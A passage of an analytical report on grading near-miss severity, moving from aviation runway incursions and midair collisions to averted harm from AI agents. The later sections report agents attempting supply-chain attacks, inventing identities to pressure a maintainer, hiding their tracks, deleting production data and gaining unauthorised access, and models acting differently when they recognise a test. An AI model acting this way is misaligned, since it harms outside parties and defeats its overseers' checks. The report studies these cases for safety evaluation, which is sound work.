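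The notice appears to use calendar years. The transport department's inspector general reports 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024, and The Air Current puts fiscal 2025 at just over 1,600, a fall of 8 or 9 percent. A 1 percent fall from the calendar 2024 total of 1,661 gives about 1,644, which fits the notice much better.

But Broderick's *U.S. Runway Safety Improved In 2024, FAA Data Shows* reported an early count of seven severe events for calendar 2024. No whole number is 44 percent more than seven, since ten would be a 43 percent rise. The FAA may have raised the 2024 count to nine after finishing its reviews. A fuller copy of the article on the site Megaproject warned that some 2024 grades could still change, and the FAA's *Runway Safety Statistics* gives the same warning about all its data.

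Either way, 9 and 13 are small numbers. Suppose that the true rate did not change and that traffic was equal in both years. Each of the 22 events is then equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a coin. The probability that at least 13 fall in the second year is

(C(22,13) + C(22,14) + … + C(22,22)) ÷ 2²² ≈ 0.26,

where C(22,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from 22. About one year in four would therefore bring a rise at least this large by chance. If the counts had been 90 and 130, the same percentage rise would have had a probability below 0.01.

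The calculation does not rule out a change in the rate. A count of 13 is consistent with a true average of about 7 to 22 events a year, so the rate could have doubled or fallen. Grading adds uncertainty too. If another panel had moved one event up to B in the first year and one down to C in the second, the counts would have been 10 and 12, a rise of 20 percent.

Longer comparisons are more informative:

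| Period | A and B incursions |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2000 | 67 |
| Fiscal 2008 | 25 |
| Fiscal 2009 | 12 |
| Fiscal 2010 | 6 |
| Fiscal 2011 | 7 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| 2024 | 7 at first, later probably 9 |
| 2025 | About 13 |

The figure for 2000 comes from the Flight Safety Foundation, and those for 2008 to 2011 from Biernbaum and Hagemann. The fall from 67 to single digits is far too large to be chance, although the wording of the categories changed in between. The fall from 22 in 2023 is also hard to attribute to chance. By the same coin-toss calculation, a split as uneven as 22 and 7 in that direction has a probability of about 0.004, or 0.015 if the later count was 9. These probabilities are somewhat too low, because 2023 drew attention for being unusually bad, and an ordinary year would probably have followed it anyway.

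A similar swing happened between fiscal 2011 and 2013, when the number of the most serious incursions rose from only seven (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2014).

The inspector general returned to the subject in March 2025, after several close calls at busy airports in early 2023. According to Ryan, the auditors found that staff mostly used incursion data to study individual airports, and that gaps in the data on causes made wider analysis difficult. Pilot errors accounted for nearly 62 percent of incursions in fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Collision at LaGuardia Airport Spotlights Longstanding Concerns Over Runway Safety* adds that the auditors credited the FAA with improving awareness and information sharing, but found no integrated approach to deploying its main safety measures.

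### The Surface Safety Metric

The FAA's main measure of runway safety, the Surface Safety Metric, uses more than the count of A and B incursions and weights events by their outcome. The FAA calculates the weights with a modelling method called the Surface Safety Risk Index, which gives an event less weight when people survive and the aircraft has little damage.

These weights are in effect the FAA's estimate of how much each kind of event matters compared with a death, but its public description of the metric does not list them. The weights determine what the metric mainly tracks. If, to use invented weights, a fatal accident counted as 1 and a severe incursion as 0.01, the rise from 9 to 13 severe incursions would add 0.04, and a single fatal accident would add 25 times as much. The metric would then mostly follow accidents, which are even rarer than severe incursions. If incursions had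 a much larger weight, the uncertainty in their grades would make the metric uncertain too.

### LaGuardia before March 2026

Late on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express regional jet landing on runway 4 at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire engine that was crossing the runway to respond to another aircraft's emergency. According to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

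The airport's recent grades had not indicated a higher risk of an accident. Newsday found four Category C incursions there in 2024 and four in 2025, and none more severe in 2025. In one of the 2025 events, a pilot entered the runway by mistake, and the controller sent a landing aircraft around when it was 0.8 miles out.

Other accounts were more alarming. Fortune (2025) described a jet at LaGuardia that braked hard and abandoned its take-off to avoid a collision, leaving a passenger with a pinched nerve. If the FAA counted this as an incursion in 2025, the grade was no higher than C. ABC57's *‘Please do something’* quoted a copilot's report that controllers cleared an aircraft to cross a runway while another was landing, and that the order to stop came "just in time".

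The absence of A and B events was also weak evidence of safety. Thirteen severe incursions a year across roughly 520 airports with control towers is an average of one per airport every 40 years. An airport ten times as dangerous as average would still usually go several years without one.

Written descriptions of earlier incidents were more informative than their letter grades. The Air Current searched public reports and found that an Airbus A320 taking off from the same runway late at night in December 2000 had passed over a snow plough. The pilots' lowest estimate of the clearance was 50 feet. One controller was handling both the tower and ground frequencies, as also appeared to be the case in 2026. In 2015, two snow ploughs crossed the holding line after a controller had cleared a Boeing 737 for take-off, and came within 180 feet of the aircraft.

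The 2026 collision also shows how a grader could give too much credit to a safeguard. LaGuardia has one of the FAA's most advanced surface surveillance systems, but the AP (2026) reports that it gave the tower no alert. The red lights that warn traffic not to enter the runway worked until about three seconds before the impact, when they were designed to turn off. A firefighter heard the controller call "stop, stop, stop" but didn't know who it was for. If the fire engine had narrowly missed the jet, an assessor using the European scheme might have counted the alarm as a remaining barrier, mistakenly assuming that it would have sounded.

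### Reagan National before January 2025

The data contained far more warning of the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

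After the accident, the safety board counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day, FlightGlobal reported. In each, the two aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, according to FLYING.

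These events had no severity grades. A helicopter pilot who reports seeing an airliner can take over responsibility for keeping clear of it, and the two may then legally pass much closer than radar separation would allow. Authorities that grade only breaches of a minimum, or only encounters that a pilot reports, can miss most of these events. NPR found just 30 near misses at the airport in the FAA's database of pilots' reports.

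The exact total is uncertain. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the first estimates, from an FAA-industry data programme, conflicted with later ones. The board formed a group to find out what data existed, who had access to them and how they were used before the accident.

The NTSB's statement of the probable cause cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failing to regularly review its routes and the available data, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The evidence included onboard collision alerts as well as the counts. AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reports that earlier TCAS resolution advisories had involved helicopters near the airport. Better grades would have helped only if someone had been responsible for looking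 at the pattern and had the authority to move the route.

### How often does a near midair collision become a collision?

To estimate accident risk from such counts, an analyst needs the probability that two aircraft collide once one has entered the cylinder around the other, which is how engineers define a near midair collision. Collision avoidance studies have commonly assumed a probability of about one in ten.

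Simple geometry gives a rough check. Seen from the direction of approach, the cylinder is a rectangle 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high, with an area of 200,000 square feet. Suppose the other aircraft is equally likely to pass through any point of the rectangle. If the aircraft have wingspans *w*₁ and *w*₂ and heights *h*₁ and *h*₂, and each fills a box of those dimensions, they touch when their centres pass within (*w*₁ + *w*₂) ÷ 2 horizontally and (*h*₁ + *h*₂) ÷ 2 vertically. The probability of a collision is then

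(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × (*h*₁ + *h*₂) ÷ 200,000.

Two airliners with 120-foot wingspans and 40-foot-high tails have a calculated collision probability of 240 × 80 ÷ 200,000, which is 0.096, or about one in ten. The true figure should be lower because an aircraft fills only a small part of the box defined by its wingspan and height. For two light aircraft with 36-foot wingspans and a height of 9 feet, the result is about 0.0065, or one in 150. A single conversion factor therefore overstates the risk for small aircraft.

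The method's estimate for Reagan National depends heavily on the choice of starting point. A regional jet of the type involved is about 76 feet wide and 25 feet high, and a Black Hawk is about 54 feet wide and 17 feet high, so they can collide only if the centre of one passes through an area of 130 × 42 = 5,460 square feet around the centre of the other. The limits for the 85 closest events form a rectangle of 3,000 × 400 feet. If the paths were spread evenly over it, the expected number of collisions in those 39 months would be 85 × 5,460 ÷ 1,200,000, or about 0.4, which is roughly one every eight years.

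The same calculation from all 15,214 events predicts eight or nine collisions, but there were none in that period. It also predicts about 1,900 events within the tighter limits, more than 20 times the 85 the board counted. The paths were clearly not spread evenly, probably because pilots who could see each other kept farther apart and the helicopter route had altitude limits. The estimate from the 85 closest events is more believable, but it would also be too high if pilots avoided closing the last few hundred feet.

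### Do frequent minor events foretell rare severe ones?

Safety managers often picture accidents as the top of a pyramid, with severe incidents below them and many minor incidents at the base. If the ratios between these layers were constant, an authority could predict accidents from the number of minor incidents and prevent accidents by reducing that number.

The share of US runway incursions graded severe varies from year to year. Between fiscal 2008 and 2010, severe incursions fell from 25 to 6 while the total fell only from 1,009 to 966, so the severe share fell from about one in 40 to one in 161. Controllers and pilots may have become better at stopping conflicts, assessors may have become more lenient, or both.

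Minor events of a particular kind in a particular place can still show how a later accident might happen. Near Reagan National, helicopters and jets repeatedly came close to each other where a helicopter route passed just under an approach, and the fatal collision happened there. But most D incursions involve a lone pilot or driver, so their total is a poor guide to conflicts between a landing aircraft and a fire engine.

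Hindsight makes even this version look stronger than it is. Reporters searched LaGuardia's records after the crash, and many airports that have had no crash probably have similar warnings in theirs. Warnings before an accident do not show that someone could have picked out that airport beforehand. Showing that would require comparing the number of later accidents at airports with many close encounters of one kind and at airports with few.

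Accidents are too rare for that comparison, but severe incursions might be common enough for a partial test. An analyst could rank airports by their C and D incursions, sorted by cause, in the first five years of Biernbaum and Hagemann's data, then check whether the high-ranking airports had more A and B incursions in the remaining years. The analyst would have to adjust for traffic, since busy airports have more incursions of every grade. Nobody appears to have published this test. Biernbaum and Hagemann wrote that the most useful next step would be to study how often incursions occur, because their own results apply only once an incursion has happened.

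## What can ratings of harm averted from AI agents take from aviation?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Sometimes an agent takes an action that could do serious damage, but something prevents the damage. For example, a permission check may refuse the command, a person may stop it, or an unrelated fault may make it fail. These are cases of averted agent harm. Whoever rates the severity of such a case has no damage to measure, as with two aircraft that miss each other.

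### How people rate these events now

Most official definitions of AI incidents depend on whether harm occurred. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event an "AI incident" if it resulted in harm and an "AI hazard" if it was only potentially harmful. According to techUK, a British trade association, the OECD also has a class of "serious" hazards, which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 likewise defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death or serious damage to property.

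Like the letter in Europe's ERCS, the OECD's class for a hazard depends on the accident that might have happened. The OECD's definitions have no equivalent of the ERCS digit, which shows how close the accident came to happening. Two commands that would have deleted the same database are hazards of the same class, even if a filter blocked one and the other failed by luck.

An event in July 2026 shows how hard the distinction is to apply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

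By the OECD's definitions, this looks like a hazard. But the OECD's monitor has two entries on the event, with explanations written by AI software, and both classify it as an incident. *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) does so because the agents directly attempted harm, although they did not succeed. *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) counts the attempt itself as harm because it damaged trust among software developers.

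The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) describes an automatic system that landed an aircraft after an emergency in flight. The OECD's incident monitor classed this as an AI incident because the system had prevented harm. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore combine damage, failed attempts and a successful landing.

AISI instead judged seriousness separately from harm. AISI (2026) called the July event "a serious incident" in its October summary but said it had caused no real-world harm.

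Even the number of events differs between sources. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts the nine runs, out of 43, that involved its model Claude Mythos 5. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records everything as one incident. A yearly total could therefore include the same event as 1, 2, 9, 10 or 19, so comparing two registers requires a common counting unit before a common severity grade.

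*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to explain in writing, before releasing an advanced system, why it does not endanger national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that explanation, so even a harmless failure could count fully if it revealed that a safeguard did not work as the developer had claimed. The rule identifies which events matter but does not rank them.

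Researchers who test agents have more detailed scales. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the July event, records how far agents went in similar simulated tests. Its five stages run from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Only the last three stages have effects outside the test. The stages do not always happen in order, and some agents tried to deliver the code without first influencing a human reviewer.

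This scale measures how far an agent got, but not how many people an attack would have affected or whether anyone would have let the code through.

### What AI researchers have borrowed from aviation

Several authors have taken methods from aviation, though mostly for collecting reports and finding causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public events involving AI agents. Like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that it cites, the registry merges several reports of one event and warns users not to use its records to estimate how often events occur.

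It also separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. When researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, the registry recorded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. A coding agent's reported deletion of a live database on the Replit platform counts as realised harm.

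The catalogue contains very few near misses. Of its 92 events in which an agent failed without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. In aviation the proportions are reversed. This is most likely because companies rarely publish agent mistakes that did no damage, while controllers must report theirs. Public catalogues are therefore a poor place to learn about averted agent harm, and the best records are probably inside the companies that run the agents.

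Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an individual's error back to an organisation's practices. Their framework sorts causes into features of the AI system, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how the agent processed information or made decisions. It can be used for hazards as well as incidents, but it doesn't rate severity. Its users may also disagree about how to classify causes, since military air traffic specialists reached little consensus when they sorted incidents with the aviation system.

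*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting along with mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that definitions of an AI incident differ in how close an event must come to harm, and treats near misses as a valuable source of learning. Nobody appears to have applied aviation's severity schemes to agents, so the worked example and the comparisons below are extrapolations from aviation, and no authority has endorsed them.

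### One deletion, three versions

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test data, and the agent mistakenly issues a command to delete the live database, which holds the records of 200,000 customers. An automatic permission check should refuse such commands, and an employee must approve any command that gets through. Another employee watches the live systems and can halt a running command. A separate system makes a backup every night.

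In the first version, the permission check refuses the command. Nobody has to decide whether to approve it, and the backups are intact.

In the second version, a setup error makes the check treat the live database as a test copy. The employee approves the command without reading it. The database then rejects the agent's login because the password expired the day before, and nothing is deleted.

The third version begins with the same two failures, but the password is valid. The command deletes 2,000 records a second for forty seconds, 80,000 in all, before the employee watching the systems stops it. The backup restores the records but not the changes customers made that day.

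An assessor who grades by what was lost will rate the third version as the most severe and the other two as equal. Under the OECD's definitions, the third is an incident and the others are hazards.

An assessor who grades control can borrow points from EUROCONTROL's RAT. A failed check, a failed approval and a late recovery each score 5, and no recovery scores 10. The first version scores 0. The second scores 5 + 5 + 10 = 20, since no person noticed the problem before the login failed. The third scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, because an employee recovered the situation late, so the second version now ranks as the worst although it did no damage.

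In the second version, the RAT would add points for the missing recovery, as it did for the two jets on parallel tracks. One could object that nobody had anything to recover from, so that step should score 0 and the total should be 10.

An assessor can imitate the ERCS to rate the worst likely outcome. All three versions get the same letter because the potential accident in each is the loss of every customer's record. For the digit, suppose the permission check has a weight of 3, approval 2, a late stop by a person 1, and the final protections, which include backups and chance, 1. As in the ERCS, the digit is half the barrier sum, rounded up.

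| Version | Records lost | Control points | Barrier sum | ERCS-style digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check refuses the command | 0 | 0 | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 4 |
| Password has expired | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Person stops it after 40 seconds | 80,000 | 15 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

Lower digits are worse, so the second and third versions now tie, and both are far more serious than the first. The only result common to all three methods is that the first version is never the worst.

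The disagreement affects what the company does next. If it grades by loss, it will investigate the third version and probably file the second with the thousands of commands that fail for ordinary reasons. An employee may then routinely renew the expired password, removing the only thing that prevented the deletion. If the company used the control score, it would have someone repair the check and ask why the employee approved the command.

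The third version also differs from a near miss in the air because some harm occurred. An assessor could grade the smaller accident that happened instead of the larger one that did not. If the smaller accident were an M0 and the larger one an X1, the two grades would have the same ERCS value, so the choice would hardly matter.

Backups make a much larger difference because a company can restore a database, while nobody can restore two airliners after a collision. A weight of 1 therefore seems too low for a good backup. With a weight of 5 for the final protections, the digits become 6, 3 and 3. The order stays the same, but every version gets a milder rating.

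Backups count as a remaining barrier only if they would have survived the agent's action. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent deleted a rental management company's live data and all its backups together, causing a 30-hour outage. An assessor who had graded a near miss at that company a week earlier might have wrongly counted the backups as a barrier, even though the agent could delete them too.

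### Practices that carry over

Assessors should establish the facts before anyone proposes a grade, as the FAA's runway team does. Ezell and colleagues recommend that agent developers and the companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. In the deletion example, the assessor would need the time of each check, the name of the approver, the database's error message and proof that the backup worked.

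Agent logs can be better evidence than aviation investigators often have. A log can show the exact command and the second it started, whereas a controller may have judged a distance by eye. Assessors should be more cautious with the agent's written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on such reasoning and on models' answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. An assessor should treat both as witness statements and check them against the log.

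Closeness and stakes need separate entries. All three versions of the deletion have the same stakes and differ only in closeness and control. If the command had targeted a worthless test copy and failed because of the expired password, control would have been just as poor, but the stakes would have been almost zero. A single score from 1 to 10 would hide which of these had changed. The ERCS avoids this problem by using a separate letter and digit.

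The record should also include what stopped the action. In AISI's case, the maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff found out by noticing unusual traffic leaving the test system. AISI concluded that in several cases the "margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

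Public reports often omit this information. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record how safeguards had performed in each event, but they left this out of their statistics because their sources covered it so poorly. So nobody can use the registry to compare how often permission checks, human approvals and monitoring stop agents, which is probably what a company choosing between them most wants to know.

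Harm averted by chance should count as a failure of control, but it can be hard to decide what was chance. A reasonable test is whether the same thing would have stopped the same command on most other days. The permission check in the first version passes this test. The expired password fails it, because the deletion would have gone through if someone hadn't been a day late in renewing the password. Expiry is meant to limit how long a stolen password is useful, so this deletion being blocked doesn't show that the security measure worked, though a company could argue that it does.

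An assessor also needs a way to decline to grade. If the company had kept no record of the error message, nobody could tell whether the login failed because of the password or because a security filter recognised the command, and the control score would depend on which it was. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as unknown when the source does not establish it, much like the RAT's "not determined". Here too, the assessor could publish the range of grades that the evidence allows.

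Independent grading by two people would be easy to add from the start. A second reviewer checked every record in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues could not report how often two people would agree. Aviation authorities have apparently gone decades without reporting this either.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation can compare most encounters in feet and nautical miles, but an agent's deletions, leaks of private data and attempts to deceive someone have no common scale. For some actions, the time left before they finish works fairly well as a measure. In the third version of the example, 120,000 records remained and the command was deleting 2,000 a second, so it was 60 seconds from finishing. This is the same calculation as dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. The PocketOS deletion took nine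 seconds, which would have left a person almost no chance to intervene.

Time is much less useful for grading a leak. Once an agent has sent one confidential file to the wrong person, the harm may be complete, and counting the remaining files would understate it. The number of steps left is also a poor substitute, because one agent may need twenty easy steps to cause damage while another needs a single step that almost always fails.

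AI agents also have no prescribed minimum like the separation distances controllers use. The closest equivalent is the limit of what the agent had permission to do. That limit works more like the holding line before a runway, where crossing without clearance counts as an incursion whether or not another aircraft was near.

But companies do not always mark an agent's limits as clearly as the painted lines on a runway. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or acting on outside targets. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's limits. AISI still classed the actions as beyond the scope of the test, and few people would disagree. In milder cases, two assessors could easily disagree about whether an agent had exceeded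 its limits, and they would produce different totals.

Early blocks also hide how far the agent would have gone. In the first version of the example, the log ends with a refusal. The agent might then have reported the problem to its user and stopped, or it might have rewritten the command or found another account with more access. These possibilities should get very different grades, and the reassuring score of 4 assumes that approval and backups would have faced the same command that the check refused.

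Assessors can extend an aircraft's track for a few seconds because an aircraft cannot change its speed or direction instantly, but an AI agent can abruptly change what it is doing. In AISI's case, when someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Stopping an attempt at one barrier may therefore prompt the agent to try a weaker one. The ERCS adds up barriers as if an event met each in turn, which is doubtful for an agent that can look for a way around them.

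Finally, the organisation that ran the agent often assigns the grade. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident after collecting the missing ones for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and reported no other cases of similar or worse severity.

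The search was very large and the company published its earlier mistake, but its conclusion depends on its own judgement of what counts as similar severity, applied partly by one of its own models. The fourth case came to light because an outsider was about to see the records, which is a good argument for outside access.

Air traffic providers often grade themselves too, but aviation has independent bodies like the UK Airprox Board. The board's *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on 15th July 2026* (2026) lists 15 encounters, with none in category A, six in B, seven in C and two in E. No comparable board appears to publish regular grades for agents. AISI has arranged for METR to review the July event independently, but that review covers one case, not a monthly sample from the whole industry.

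### Running the episode again

A large advantage of agents over aircraft is that investigators can put the same model back in the same situation many times and see what it does. Stroeve and colleagues had to rely on simulated pilots, but investigators of an agent can run the model that took the action, provided the developer still has it.

Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July event. They stopped the record just before the agent submitted its malicious code and gave the model a summary of its work up to that point. Agents routinely continue long tasks from such summaries. The model then carried on for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses from websites and tools, so no action reached the real internet.

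The researchers also changed the facts in the summary, adding hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 such additions. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12 percent), though with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percent.

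Once the summary contained about four of the additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when questioned, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when the task resumed. An investigator who interviewed the agent after an averted harm, as the FAA might interview a pilot, could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

To find out whether the July event was a one-off, the team then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs. The rate was 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent or less for four other models, and zero for the remaining two.

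The estimate depends heavily on where a replay starts. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. In the new scenarios, which began after failed attempts to solve the challenge, it went as far as delivery in 60 percent. Replays from the moment before the attack ended in an attack every time. All three figures are correct, but an assessor who wants to know how dangerous a deployment is should start where an ordinary task starts, because starting just before the worst moment mostly shows that the agent would finish what it had begun.

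Replay also measures only part of the risk of harm. The probability that harm follows is roughly

*P*(harm) = *P*(agent attempts it) × *P*(every safeguard fails, given an attempt).

Replays can estimate how often an agent attempts the harmful action. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on people such as the maintainer, whose responses are invented in the simulation. With an attempt rate of 60 percent, the chance of harm per run would be 0.6 percent if maintainers accepted 1 in 100 malicious contributions of this kind, and 6 percent if they accepted 1 in 10 (both acceptance rates are made up). A company could measure how often attempts get past its own checks by sending harmless test commands through them, which would be more informative than assigning weights to barriers by judgement.

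Rare harms remain hard to estimate. If an agent does no harm in 300 replays, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day would want to rule out much lower rates, which could take hundreds of thousands of replays.

Some models also behave differently because they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July event because it often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. It described its tools' results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs of the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 rarely suggested that the scenarios were a test of its conduct, but Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether those models attacked less because they were safer or because they recognised the test.

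Replays can, however, show what usually stops the agent, which a single event seldom does. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both delivered no malicious code in the 100 scenarios, so a count of attacks would rank them equal. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack out of scope or harmful. In aviation terms, GPT-5.5 looks more like an agent stopped by an expired password, and it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 looks better controlled, though it also tended to suspect that someone was testing it.
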